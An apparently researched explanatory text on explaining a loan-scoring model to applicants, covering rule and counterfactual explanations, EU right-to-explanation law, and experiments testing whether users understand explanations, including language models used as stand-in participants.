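A short rule fits too many cases, as one Vancouver participant complained about a rule for recognising a bird. A complete set of rules can be enormous, even when the model is simple. The lender's formula fits on one line, but it gives each combination of debt share and time in the job its own income threshold. Even using only whole numbers, the lender would need 200 rules to describe every refusal exactly for debt shares from 30 to 49 per cent and zero to nine years in the job.

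*How Simple Can It Get?* (2026) compared three simplified forms of rules for loans and fraud with the short equation they came from. Participants found all three easier than the equation, but simplifying reduced predictive accuracy somewhat, so most lenders would have to compromise between the two. For every form, participants correctly answered 92 to 100 per cent of questions about the effect of a stated condition, so the simpler rules mainly felt easier. Finance specialists and AI researchers also preferred different forms, which is a reason to ask the intended readers which they prefer.

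Readers can safely conclude more from a complete set of rules than from a single rule. If a faithful set of refusal rules covers every refusal, an applicant who matches none of them will get the loan. Drawing the same conclusion from a single anchor is the inverse error, because the model may also refuse applicants who don't match that anchor. The two kinds of rule look identical on the page, and Jin and colleagues class all rules as global while listing Anchors among the algorithms that can produce them. A team could therefore test a card that seems to describe the whole model and then build software that explains one case. Showing several anchors only partly solves the problem. In Ribeiro and colleagues' simulations, ten well-chosen anchors covered about half of the cases in the rearrest data.

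Jin and colleagues suggest trimming long rules and trees and making the details available on request. The lender can safely hide rules that don't apply to Ana, as long as it tells her that they exist. It should be more careful about shortening her own rule, because dropping the condition about time in the job would reduce precision from 0.96 to 0.84. For trees, Jin and colleagues recommend highlighting the branch that applies to the user, since many participants looked for their own place in the tree. Ana could then follow her own path and still see that there are others.

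An anchor has no other branches to show, so the lender has to state the rule's limits in words: *We refuse nearly everyone with a debt share of at least 40 per cent and at most five years in the job. The exceptions have high incomes. We also refuse many people outside this group, for example someone with an income of 40 thousand, a debt share of 39 per cent and four years in the job.* The example guards against the inverse error more concretely than a general warning would. For the applicant who scored −0.1, the lender should probably skip the rule and tell her that she needs to lower her debt share by half a percentage point.

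## Showing users what would change the outcome

If an applicant learns that lowering her debt share by half a percentage point would get her the loan, she can act on that without understanding the rest of the model. The explanation gives her a counterfactual, the nearest case with a different prediction. It also gives her what researchers call *algorithmic recourse*, a way to reverse a decision by changing something within her control. Ana is further from the pass mark and could reach it in several ways, so the lender has to decide which to show her.

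### Finding the nearest approval

Much of the software for this builds on *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), in which Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell treat the search as an optimisation problem. The software looks for the case x′ that minimises

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the user's case, x′ is the new case, f(x′) is the model's score for the new case, y′ is the score the user needs, and d is the distance between the two cases. The first part penalizes any gap between the new case's score and y′, and the second penalizes distance from the user's case. λ sets how much weight the first part gets, and the software raises it until the score is close enough to y′.

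For Ana, y′ is 0. With λ at 1, the best case has a debt share of 36.75 per cent and scores −0.25, which is still a refusal, because going further would add more to the distance than it took off the penalty. With λ at 100, the debt share is 35.51 per cent, still just short of a pass. The software therefore has to check its final answer or aim slightly above the pass mark. VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues point out in *Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions* that a counterfactual that doesn't work wastes the effort of anyone who follows it and may leave the lender liable.

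Wachter and colleagues measure the distance between the two cases by dividing the gap in each feature by a typical gap for that feature, then adding up the results. If the typical gaps are again 10 thousand in income, 10 points of debt share and 3 years in the job, Ana's options compare as follows.

| Single change | New value | Distance | What Ana would have to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt share | 35.5 per cent | 0.45 | Cut her debt payments by 2,070 a year |
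| Years in job | 6.8 | 0.6 | Stay for another 1.8 years |
| Income | 55 thousand | 0.9 | Earn another 9 thousand a year |

Adding up the gaps favours changing only one figure. The nearest-neighbour formula squares the gaps first, and by that measure the nearest approval requires small changes to all three figures, to an income of 47.2 thousand, a debt share of 37.5 per cent and 5.6 years in the job. Its distance is 0.34 with squaring but 0.57 with plain addition, so under plain addition it is further away than the change in debt share alone.

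There is little evidence for designers' usual assumption that fewer changes are easier to understand. *An Empirical Investigation of Users’ Assessment of XAI Explanations*, by Liedeker, Düsing and colleagues, reports a survey of 280 people about explanations from a credit-risk model. In the preliminary results, people gave similar ratings to counterfactuals that named one, two or three features.

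### The nearest change may not be the easiest

The distance formula scales each step by how much applicants typically differ, which says little about how hard a change is to make. To get her debt share down to 35.5 per cent, Ana may have to pay off a whole loan. Waiting 1.8 years is further away by the formula, but all she has to do is keep her job. (If she wants the money to repair a leaking roof, of course, 1.8 years is too long.)

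The formula also changes one figure while holding the others fixed, but a raise would lower Ana's debt share, because debt share is a percentage of income. If her income rose to 49.5 thousand and her debt payments stayed the same, her debt share would fall to 37.2 per cent and she would score 0.01. She therefore needs a raise of only 3.5 thousand. A lender that told her to earn 55 thousand, a raise of 9 thousand, would be describing its formula correctly but giving her poor advice. Counting only the raise, the distance is 0.35, which is smaller than the distance for the cut in her debt share.

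### Ruling out useless suggestions

Unless developers fix some features and limit the values of others, the software may suggest that an applicant become younger. For *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) generated counterfactuals for house prices. They fixed the postcode, the energy efficiency and whether the house was a monument. They also required at least one bathroom and 30 square metres of living area, and allowed no construction year after 2024. These limits keep the results plausible, but a homeowner couldn't act on every suggestion, because the software could still change the construction year.

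Ana's lender would need both kinds of limit. Her years in the job can only go up, and by no more than one a year. An applicant aged 22 can't have spent twelve years in a job, so the software should rule that out even if it were the smallest change that would get the loan approved.

Since the lender doesn't know which change would suit Ana, it can also offer her several. Asking for the three nearest cases won't help much, because they might be debt shares of 35.5, 35.4 and 35.3 per cent. Diverse Counterfactual Explanations (DiCE), which Ramaravind Mothilal and two colleagues introduced in 2020, looks for a whole set of k cases at once and minimises

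(1/k) × Σ loss(c) + (λ₁/k) × Σ d(c, x) − λ₂ × diversity

The sums run over the cases c in the set, and the loss penalizes any case that doesn't get the answer the user wants. Two cases a distance D apart have a diversity of 1 − 1/(1 + D)². Paying down debt and waiting are 1.05 apart, so their diversity is 0.76. Debt shares of 35.5 and 35.4 per cent are 0.01 apart, so their diversity is only 0.02.

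### One counterfactual, three wordings

The lender can write the same counterfactual in any of the three forms. As a feature, it could read: *Your debt share was 4.5 percentage points too high.* As an example: *An applicant with your income and time in the job, but a debt share of 35.5 per cent, would get the loan.* As a rule: *If your debt share were 35.5 per cent or less and nothing else changed, you would get the loan.*

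Only the rule makes it explicit that 34 per cent would also work. With the example, Ana has to assume this, and with a more complicated model she could be wrong. The feature wording is the shortest, but she might not realise that it holds only if her other two figures stay the same.

### A single target or a range

Some software produces ranges from the start, called *interval* or *region-based* counterfactuals. For Ana, the range could be an income of at least 46 thousand, a debt share of at most 35.5 per cent and at least five years in the job. An applicant who only just meets all three limits scores 0, so everyone who meets them gets the loan. Loosening one limit means tightening another. If Ana might lose her overtime and the lender wanted to allow for an income of 43 thousand, the limit on her debt share would have to fall to 34 per cent. VanNostrand and colleagues warn that not every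 method guarantees the outcome across the whole range.

A 2023 experiment compared explanations that gave ranges with explanations that gave single points. Its 252 participants, all in the United States, took the role of refused loan applicants. A random forest made the decisions from four features: the applicant's income, a co-applicant's income, the loan amount and the loan term. Participants answered four questions about which of three changes was most likely to get the loan approved, four about what the decision on a new application would be, and four about which feature of an approved application could worsen the least before the loan would be refused.

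| Average result | Single point | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, out of 12 | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Self-rated understanding, out of 25 | 13.49 | 18.33 |
| Predictions made with confidence, out of 4 | 1.31 | 2.17 |

This is a large difference. If the questions about slipping offered all four features, someone guessing would have got about 4.3 answers right, only slightly fewer than people who saw single points. Many of those people (45 of 125) judged a new application by how close it was to the point, which is unreliable because a nearby application can still be on the wrong side of the line. People who saw ranges mostly had to check whether the new figures fell inside them. The ranges contained more of the information needed to answer the questions, and people used it correctly. The experiment had no group without explanations, so it doesn't show whether single points helped at all.

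VanNostrand and colleagues also presented each kind as a table, as sentences or as a picture with number lines. They found no clear effect of format on understanding, but people who saw pictures finished the questions in about six minutes, compared with just over eight for those who saw sentences.

A range with both a lower and an upper limit can also mislead readers. One range in the experiment was an applicant income of $412 to $1,013. A reader could easily conclude that the model refuses anyone who earns more, but applicants with incomes outside the range may be approved or refused. This is the inverse error again, and the lender can avoid it by writing "at least" or "at most" wherever its model allows.

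Röber and colleagues did include a group without explanations. They recruited 236 people online and gave each of them one of four things alongside an AI's estimates of Dutch house prices: nothing, SHAP scores, a single-point counterfactual or a range. The counterfactuals described what would have made the AI's estimate €50,000 lower. There were three rounds:

1. For 20 houses, participants saw the AI's estimate and the explanation, then estimated the true price.
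2. For another 20, they saw neither, and guessed both the true price and what the AI would say. They got feedback and the explanation afterwards.
3. For 30 more, they chose whether to let the AI estimate the price or do it themselves.

Ranges were the only kind of explanation that did significantly better than giving no explanation. They brought people's estimates closer to the true price in the first round and led people to choose the AI more often in the third. This advantage disappeared for houses with three of the ten features hidden. In the second round, none of the explanations made people better at predicting either the price or the AI's output.

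The paper's abstract overstates the results when it describes ranges as clearly superior to the other explanations. There was no significant difference between the kinds of explanation, and the effect of single points only narrowly missed significance in the first round (p = 0.079). Getting people to choose the AI more often is also a success only if the AI is more accurate than they are. People in this study did tend to make bigger errors on their own, but the researchers did not vary the AI's accuracy, so they couldn't test whether ranges help people notice a bad model.

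The two experiments suggest that people can use a range well while they are looking at it. VanNostrand and colleagues kept the explanation on screen for every question and found a large benefit, while Röber and colleagues removed it in the second round and found no benefit. This matters less for Ana than for a student, because she can keep the letter.

### Letting users set the limits

Ana knows better than the lender which changes she can manage. In User Feedback-based Counterfactual Explanation (UFCE), users state which features they could change and by how much. The method then searches within those limits for the nearest suitable cases, changing one, two or three features. Suppose the most Ana could manage is an extra 3 thousand in income, a 3-point cut in her debt share and one more year in her job. None of these changes would be enough alone. But an income of 49 thousand with a debt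 share of 37 per cent would score exactly 0, and a debt share of 37 per cent with six years in the job would score 0.2.

*The role of user feedback in enhancing understanding and trust* (Suffian, Kuhl and colleagues, 2025) compared UFCE with DiCE in an online game about feeding an alien. Players chose leaves from five plants on a limited budget. Three of the plants mattered, and one of those helped only if the diet also contained enough of the other two. After a failed attempt, players with UFCE or DiCE could press a button for a suggestion, while the control group had no button.

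Of the 101 people who took part, 86 finished and 70 were included in the analysis: 24 in the control group, 20 with UFCE and 26 with DiCE. Players with UFCE scored highest in the game, followed by those with DiCE and then the control group, and all the differences were significant. Both groups with explanations were also better than the control group at naming the plants that mattered. But UFCE players were no better at this than DiCE players, so they may have scored higher because they received better suggestions, not because they understood more.

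According to the paper's abstract, UFCE also improved satisfaction and trust. UFCE players did find the suggestions more actionable and felt safer relying on them, but most satisfaction questions showed no significant difference, and trust in the system was about the same in all three groups. The groups were small, and data-quality checks removed 10 of the 36 DiCE players but only 3 of the 23 UFCE players. Both methods took the players' own limits into account, so the experiment compares two programs but doesn't show whether asking people for their limits makes a difference.

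### Do people want to know what to change?

Miller's review made counterfactuals popular partly because everyday explanations are contrastive and selective. Ahn, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, tested whether people prefer explanations with those qualities. They analysed answers from 698 people. Each person read one of six scenarios, such as a medical diagnosis, a film recommendation or a loan refusal, and ranked six explanations of the decision. One explanation listed all the causes. The others were a counterfactual, a contrast with someone who got the opposite result, a contrast with the user's own past, and two comparisons with people who got the same result.

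Overall, people ranked the complete list highest on every measure, including how understandable and how useful it was. They ranked counterfactuals second to last for being understandable and for giving enough information. The exception was the loan refusal, where counterfactuals and contrasts with another person were the most popular. Some participants wrote that such explanations gave them something to apply to their own lives. People plausibly care most about what to change when they have just been refused something they might still get.

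Counterfactuals also did slightly better in Liedeker and colleagues' credit-risk survey, where about 75 per cent of people found them understandable, compared with about 70 per cent for a plain list of features. Only about 40 per cent thought that either gave enough detail. Adding an "even if" clause raised that share to more than half. Ana's might read: *Even if you earned 50 thousand, we would refuse you, unless your debt share also fell to 37.5 per cent.* Both studies collected opinions about invented or unfamiliar decisions, so they show which explanations people like, not what people could do with them.

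### When following the advice doesn't work

A counterfactual describes the model as it was on the day the software ran. Suppose Ana uses her savings to clear a loan and applies again a month later with a debt share of 35.5 per cent. In the meantime, the lender has introduced its extra one-point deduction, which still applies to her. She now scores slightly worse than before and has spent her savings. The lender could deal with this by promising to honour its advice for, say, six months.

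Ana could also improve her score without becoming better able to repay. A relative might take over one of her loans on paper while she kept making the payments. She would then get the new loan but might not be able to afford it. If many applicants did this, debt share would stop predicting who repays, and the lender would have to change its model. The advice it had given everyone else would then no longer be reliable.

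Some advice makes people suspicious of the model. In the experiment by VanNostrand and colleagues, the suggested changes, such as asking for a larger loan to get approved, puzzled 69 of the 252 participants. There can be a sensible reason for this (small loans may not be profitable), but the explanation didn't include one, and a few participants wondered whether the lender was "predatory" or "sketchy". A lender that finds such advice in its model's output should either explain it or fix the model.

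Counterfactuals can expose discrimination in the same way, unless the limits on the search hide it. Suppose the lender deducts half a point from everyone in one district, and Ana's colleague, who would otherwise score 0.3, lives there. With no limits, the software could report that the colleague would get the loan with a different postcode. With the postcode fixed, it would suggest lowering the colleague's debt share from 34 per cent to 33, which would not reveal the deduction. Röber and colleagues fixed the postcode, and Liedeker and colleagues discarded counterfactuals that changed a person's sex. Both choices are reasonable because nobody can act on such suggestions, but a lender checking its model for bias should run the search again without those limits.

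### What EU law requires

The customer in the Austrian mobile phone case asked for an explanation and received very little. The credit agency, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. It also sent her a score that suggested very good credit, although the assessment behind the refusal had treated her as unable to pay €10 a month. A court in Vienna asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what the agency had to tell her under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and the Court answered in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22.

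The judgment recognises "a genuine right to an explanation" of decisions that are based solely on automated processing and significantly affect someone. The right's main purpose is to let people give their view of the decision and contest it. Neither a bare formula nor a detailed description of every step is acceptable. For credit profiles like the one in this case, the national court could accept an explanation of the extent to which different personal data would have led to a different result, which fairly describes a counterfactual.

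The ruling allows counterfactuals but does not require them. A counterfactual alone may not be enough, because the customer must also be able to tell which of her data the company used. If Ana's lender told her only to reduce her debt share to 35.5 per cent, she wouldn't know that it had also considered her income and her time in the job. A fuller letter could read: *We used your income, your debt share and your time in the job. We would have approved you if your debt share had been at most 35.5 per cent, your income at least 55 thousand, or your time in the job at least 6.8 years, with the other two unchanged.* Ana can check the figures under a separate right to see her data.

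A lender can't refuse to explain a decision just by calling its model a trade secret. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union, the lender must give the allegedly secret information to the regulator or a court, which then decides how much the applicant may see. National laws can't rule out access in advance.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act, *Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, adds another right. It covers decisions that an organisation bases on output from certain high-risk systems. A person can ask for an explanation if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them and they believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then explain what part the system played and the main elements of the decision. Systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness count as high-risk, as the trade body Leaseurope notes. Unlike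 the GDPR right in the Austrian case, Article 86 does not require the decision to be fully automated, so it can also cover a decision a loan officer makes after looking at a score.

The start date of Article 86 is open to argument. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act after delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. The Act's general date of application is still 2 August 2026, except for particular obligations and kinds of system, according to a law firm's guide, SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*. For the kind of high-risk systems that includes credit scoring, Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date as 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in the Act's chapter on enforcement, not its chapter on high-risk systems, which suggests that it has applied since August 2026. A lender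 could argue that the right depends on the postponed rules and starts with them. That argument would be of little use to Ana's lender, because its formula decides without human involvement and the GDPR already entitles her to an explanation.

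## Testing whether users understand the model

A letter that satisfies a court may still leave Ana unable to predict what the lender would do with a different application. The lender can only find out by testing the letter on people, a step many developers skip. *Evaluating XAI* (van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues, 2021) cites a review of 62 papers on explainable AI. Of these, 97 per cent stressed that explanations meet a need of users, but 41 per cent had not tested theirs on users.

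### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, distinguish three levels of evaluation.

| Level | What it involves | What Ana's lender could do |
|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | Real users do the real task, or part of it | Follow refused applicants for a year and see who acts on the letter and gets a loan |
| Human-grounded | Lay people do a simplified task | Ask volunteers to predict decisions about invented applicants |
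| Functionally grounded | Nobody takes part, and a formula stands in for human judgement | Count the conditions in each rule |

The first level gives the strongest evidence but takes the most resources. The third takes few resources, but Doshi-Velez and Kim consider it most appropriate when experiments with people have already validated the kind of model being evaluated. For example, Ana's lender could reasonably count the new concepts in a draft letter, since new concepts slowed readers down in experiments by Narayanan and colleagues and by Lage and colleagues.

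### Planning before recruiting

Van der Waa and colleagues make three sets of recommendations for tests with people. The first set, on the purpose of the explanation, says that researchers should define each effect they expect, draw a diagram of how the effects influence one another, and borrow from existing theories in fields such as psychology. For example, they could define an effect as "applicants can predict the decision on a new application", since "applicants understand the model" is too vague to test.

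The second set covers the task, the participants and the setting. In their study of advice on insulin doses, van der Waa and colleagues asked healthy participants to imagine having diabetes, because real patients vary in what they know and often hold mistaken beliefs. That makes sense for comparing explanations in general, but a lender testing whether its own letter works needs participants like its applicants, including those with mistaken beliefs. Van der Waa and colleagues also prefer a quiet room to an online study, where the quality of answers is uncertain.

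The third set is about measurement. Researchers should measure both what people report and what they do, avoid drawing attention to the explanations, and check for biases. For example, one explanation might do better just because its layout is clearer, so van der Waa and colleagues gave participants a usability questionnaire.

### Four measures and what they miss

In forward simulation, users predict the model's output for a given case. In Doshi-Velez and Kim's version, they see an explanation while predicting. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, object that this often makes the task trivial because many explanations reveal the output, so they explain one set of cases and test users on another. Even then, a correct prediction doesn't show how the user reached it, and the user may have guessed.

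In counterfactual simulation, users say what would have to change for the model to give a different output. For example, a refused applicant might have an income of 44 thousand, a debt share of 36 per cent, four years in the job and a score of −0.8. Correct answers include a debt share of 32 per cent or an income of 52 thousand. An income of a million is also correct, but anyone could suggest it without having seen an explanation, so the lender should ask for the smallest change that would work. Hase and Bansal use a variant that is easier to mark, in which they edit the case themselves and ask users to predict the new output.

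Researchers can also ask users to name the decisive feature. In a study by Van der Waa and colleagues, participants saw 18 situations with the system's advice, then predicted the advice for 30 new ones and picked the factor that had decided it. Picking the factor tests whether people know which factor the system used, but not whether they know its thresholds. It also suits some models better than others, because some decisions have no single decisive feature. Ana's debt share clearly decided her refusal, but no one feature is decisive for an applicant with scores of +1.0, +1.0 and −1.0.

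The quickest way to measure understanding is to ask users to rate their own. Van der Waa and colleagues used eight questions with seven-point scales, so that the result would depend less on the wording of any one question. Self-ratings show whether people feel they understand, which matters if a confused applicant is likely to give up, but they are poor evidence of actual understanding, as Baer and colleagues found with heatmaps. Hase and Bansal also found no sign that people's ratings of an explanation predicted how much it helped them in counterfactual simulation. Yet of the 97 papers that Rong and colleagues reviewed, 22 measured how well people thought they understood, and only 9 of those also tested how well they did understand.

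### A test for the loan model

Suppose the lender wants to know whether feature scores like Ana's teach people how it decides. It could proceed as follows:

1. **State the goal.** After studying ten explained decisions, a lay user should be able to predict the decision on a new applicant.
2. **Choose the measure.** Forward simulation fits this goal. If the goal were to help people get a loan, counterfactual simulation would fit better.
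3. **Add a no-explanation group.** Assign half of the participants to it at random.
4. **Train.** Everyone studies the same ten applicants, with their figures and the decisions. Only the explanation group also sees how much each feature added to or took off the score.
5. **Test on new cases.** Take the training material away, show 20 new applicants and require a prediction for each.
6. **Ask for the rule.** Participants describe in their own words how the lender decides, then rate their understanding. Asking earlier would prompt them to look for a rule they might otherwise have missed.

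Someone who guesses will get 10 of the 20 predictions right on average. The chance of getting 15 or more right by luck is about 2 per cent, compared with nearly 6 per cent for 14 or more, so 15 is a sensible pass mark for one person. If 100 people all guessed, about two would still pass.

The no-explanation group matters because people can learn a lot from the decisions alone. Hase and Bansal's students answered about 71 per cent of the questions about an income model correctly before seeing any explanations. If the lender's explanation group averages 15 and the other group 12, the explanations account for three extra correct answers, not five. With 30 people in each group and scores that typically vary by 2.5, luck alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about 1.3.

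Hase and Bansal tested each student before and after adding explanations to the training examples, with no separate comparison group. This design needs fewer people, but some of the improvement could come from seeing the same examples a second time.

The written descriptions help interpret the scores. Someone who gets 16 answers right and writes "they add up all three, and debt counts most" has probably understood the model. Another person with the same score who writes "they refuse people with debts" may have been lucky, or may know more than they can put into words, as some of Baer and colleagues' participants seemed to.

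### When common sense is enough

The 2 per cent figure is based on the assumption that people who don't understand the model will guess at random, but they will probably use common sense. An applicant with an income of 90 thousand, a debt share of 5 per cent and 15 years in the job scores 15.5. One with an income of 20 thousand, a debt share of 60 per cent and no time in the job scores −10. People can predict both decisions without an explanation.

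If 16 of the 20 test cases were that obvious, people could get those right and guess the other four, for an average of 18. Nearly everyone in both groups would pass. A lender that looked only at the explanation group would conclude, without good reason, that its explanations were excellent. The explanations could add at most two correct answers to the average, so a lender that compared the groups might conclude, also without good reason, that they were useless.

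The lender can prevent this by choosing cases in which common shortcuts work only half the time. The first three shortcuts in the table are to approve anyone who is at least as good as the average applicant on one feature. The last is to approve anyone who is at least as good on two of the three features.

| Income, debt share, years | Score and decision | Income only | Debt share only | Years only | Two of three |
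|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 38, 35, 8 | 0.8, approved | Wrong | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| 55, 45, 5 | −1.0, refused | Wrong | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| 50, 25, 2 | 1.0, approved | Right | Right | Wrong | Right |
| 30, 28, 2 | −1.6, refused | Right | Wrong | Right | Right |

With five cases of each type, every shortcut gets 10 out of 20, the same as guessing or answering "approved" every time. To do better, people need some idea of how much each feature counts. But these cases are harder than the lender's usual ones, so the scores won't measure how often people could predict its everyday decisions.

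If a model is usually right, people can also predict its output by working out the true answer and ignoring the model. Hase and Bansal therefore balanced their test cases between those the model got right and those it got wrong.

### Testing for unsupported conclusions

Someone could pass the 20-case test and still read too much into a letter. One way to check for this is to use the statements with which Xuan and colleagues measured over-interpretation. Participants could answer "true", "false" or "cannot infer from the explanation", and the last was correct whenever the explanation did not show whether the statement was true.

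The explanations concerned models that predicted the risk of disease from seven measurements. In one counterfactual, a person with a glucose level of 150 and a body mass index of 29 would have had a low predicted risk. The unsupported statement was that these two measurements had influenced the person's result more than any others. That may have been true, but a counterfactual shows only one change that would be enough to alter the prediction.

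For Ana, the lender could pair the counterfactual "with a debt share of 35.5 per cent, you would have got the loan" with the statement "your debt share affected your score more than anything else". The statement is true, but the correct answer is "cannot infer" because the counterfactual doesn't establish it. The lender has to mark answers only by what the explanation supports, even though it knows its own formula.

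Xuan and colleagues' participants chose "cannot infer" for an average of 1.9 statements out of eight, when it was correct for four. Even with counterfactuals, the least misleading kind of explanation, only 39 per cent recognised the unsupported statement. People who did well on the supported statements were no better at spotting the unsupported ones, so testing users on supported statements can't replace testing them on unsupported ones. Participants were also nearly as confident about the unsupported statements (67 out of 100) as about the supported ones (72).

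These figures depend partly on the statements, because each kind of explanation needed its own statements and, as Xuan and colleagues acknowledge, some may have been harder than others. The method is most useful for finding particular mistakes that a lender can then correct in its letter.

### Predicting the AI or making a decision

Most tests of understanding ask people to study the AI. In real life, people usually have something else to do and may barely look at an explanation. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested whether results from people studying the AI carry over to people who have something else to do.

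Two online experiments used the same 24 photographs of meals. In the first, 183 people predicted whether an AI would decide that fat made up at least a certain percentage of the nutrients on the plate. This was a proxy for the real task. In the second, 102 people made that decision themselves. Of these, 65 saw the AI's recommendation with an explanation, and the rest saw the recommendation alone or had no AI.

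The explanations were either four photographs of similar meals or a list of the main ingredients the AI had recognised. Buçinca and colleagues describe the lists as general rules, but the lists look more like feature explanations than if-then rules.

People's opinions reversed between the two tasks. When predicting the AI's decisions, 62 per cent preferred the version with example photographs, and 58 per cent trusted it more. When making their own decisions, 63 per cent preferred the version with ingredient lists, and 65 per cent trusted it more. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

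Accuracy in the proxy task didn't predict accuracy in the decision task either. In the proxy task, people were right 64 per cent of the time with both kinds of explanation. In the decision task, the two kinds did about equally well when the AI was right. When it was wrong, people made the correct decision 63 per cent of the time with examples but only 48 per cent with ingredient lists, the kind they had preferred and trusted more.

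A flaw in the proxy task weakens the comparison. Participants could see the true fat content and the AI was right about three-quarters of the time, so anyone who simply gave the true answer would have scored about 75 per cent, well above the actual average. A proxy task balanced as Hase and Bansal recommend might have predicted the real decisions better. The experiments are good evidence that a proxy task can mislead, but they don't show that all proxy tasks do.

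Buçinca and colleagues suspect that the results differed because the proxy task forced people to think about the explanations. In a follow-up, 11 people thought aloud while making their own decisions, and 8 preferred the examples, as in the proxy task. Talking may have made them more attentive, so asking users to think aloud during a test may change the behaviour researchers want to observe.

This matters more for loan officers than for Ana. An officer with forty applications to review can accept the recommendation and ignore the explanation, so the lender needs to test officers on real decisions. Ana has a strong reason to read her letter closely, so her situation is more like the proxy task.

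### Language models as stand-in participants

Tests with people are slow and expensive, so researchers have looked for substitutes. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) trained software agents to do the same tasks as participants, to identify promising explanations before a user study. In *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs*, Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues (2024) repeated a study comparing counterfactual and causal explanations, with seven language models in place of the human participants. They reproduced most of the original conclusions, but the results varied with the model and with whether it had access to its earlier answers.

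Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley made a larger attempt in *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026). They adapted five studies of people, used 14 multimodal models (language models that can also take in images), and compared results using a rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings have the same order and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

| Study | What the original participants did | Average correlation |
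|---|---|---|
| Engagement | Rated how likely they were to see a recommended film | 0.76 |
| Teaching | Learned to predict outcomes from explained cases | 0.71 |
| Reliance | Judged people's incomes, with or without an AI's advice | 0.67 |
| Model improvement | Edited training data to make a medical model more accurate | 0.57 |
| Recourse | Rated their willingness to follow advice after a loan refusal | 0.51 |

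The overall average was 0.65, which is less impressive than it sounds because the teaching, reliance and model improvement studies each ranked only three conditions. A random order of three correlates positively with the correct one half the time and matches it exactly one time in six. Still, eight of the 14 models matched the human order exactly in the teaching study, far more than one in six. The recourse figure measures whether the models were less willing to follow advice that required bigger changes, as people had been, so it compares the models with people only indirectly.

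The models did worst where the human results were close together. In the model improvement study, two of the Claude models had a correlation of −0.5. Across 26 comparisons from four of the studies, the models tended to agree with people more when the human results differed more. This limits their usefulness, because a lender needs the most help when two drafts of a letter are almost equally good. Kenny and colleagues also found that some models misread the figures they received or made poor use of feedback from earlier attempts.

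In another task, the models identified people's professions from short biographies so well without help that explanations had little room to improve their answers, so Kenny and colleagues left it out of the main results. They also had to reconstruct some materials because the originals were unavailable. For the teaching study, they replaced a task about blood alcohol with an artificial one because the models had probably seen the real formula in training.

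The method compares rankings and does not try to reproduce people's scores. It might show that one letter is better than another, but not whether a typical applicant would get 12 or 16 predictions right out of 20. None of the five studies measured unsupported conclusions, so a model's success in them doesn't show whether it would make the same misreadings as Ana. Collecting more answers from a model makes its ranking more stable, but not necessarily more like people's.

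Kenny and colleagues don't propose that models replace human testers. The lender could have several models compare six drafts, then try the best two or three on applicants. This screening could eliminate the draft that people would have understood best.

### Signs of a bad test

These are reasons to doubt a claim that users understood a model:

- **The test reuses the explained cases.** Hase and Bansal found this in three earlier studies. Participants may only have remembered or read off the answers.
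- **Participants can skip cases.** In Ribeiro and colleagues' test of anchors, students could answer "I don't know". Scoring only the cases people answer favours explanations that apply to very few.
- **One answer is usually right.** If 15 of the lender's 20 test cases were refusals, someone who answered "refused" every time would reach the pass mark.
- **There is no group without explanations.** A high score may then reflect easy cases or practice.
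- **The participants are unlike the users.** *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) tested explanations on 28 student volunteers, 18 of whom described themselves as very familiar with language models. Its results may not apply to people who rarely use them.
- **The only evidence is ratings.** People can be satisfied with an explanation they have misunderstood.
- **The researchers chose the pass mark afterwards.** With 20 predictions, moving it from 15 to 14 nearly triples the number of guessers who pass.

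## Which form users understand best

Several teams have compared forms of explanation by giving them to different groups of people and testing every group the same way. No form has consistently done best. Rawshan and colleagues list earlier comparisons that favoured rules from Anchors, weights from LIME, decision trees over weighted sums, and weights again in a text-editing task. The results disagree partly because the studies used different tests. Naming the reason for a decision, predicting the next one and changing one require different information, and no form supplies all of it equally well.

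### Naming the fact that decided a case

Rules do best when people have to identify what a decision depended on. In the first of two experiments by van der Waa and colleagues, 45 people learned about a system that advised a higher or lower dose of insulin than usual. Each situation had three facts, such as the temperature, planned exercise and hours of sleep. One group saw rules that gave the point at which the advice would change, such as a certain temperature. Another saw two past situations, one where the same advice had proved right and one where different advice had proved right. The third group saw no explanations.

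In the test, with new situations and no explanations, people who had learned from rules named the decisive fact more often than either of the other groups (p < 0.001). People who had learned from examples did no better than those who had learned without explanations (p = 0.796). But even the group without explanations was right nearly 70 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. Common sense helps here, since most people would expect exercise to affect an insulin dose more than mood would, and mood was one of three facts that never mattered.

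A later online experiment with 280 people compared three forms of explanation, each laid out as either a chart or a bulleted list. Participants saw a model's prediction of someone's risk of obesity or of reoffending, along with LIME's feature scores, a rule from Anchors or a counterfactual. A control group saw only the prediction. Participants then ticked the features they thought the model had used. The researchers calculated precision, here the share of ticked features that were in the explanation.

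In the obesity task, median precision was 0.9 with rules, above 0.5 with feature scores, and about 0.3 with counterfactuals, which was much the same as with no explanation. Layout made a smaller difference. People found more of the features in rules and feature scores when reading text, but did better with counterfactuals as charts.

The scoring put counterfactuals at a disadvantage. Ana's counterfactual mentions only her debt share, so if she ticked income, debt share and time in the job, her precision would be a third, even though the lender uses all three. With the earlier rule, which mentions all three, the same ticks would give a precision of 1. The experiment shows that people can find the relevant features in a rule, but the low score for counterfactuals doesn't show that people misunderstood them.

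### Predicting new cases

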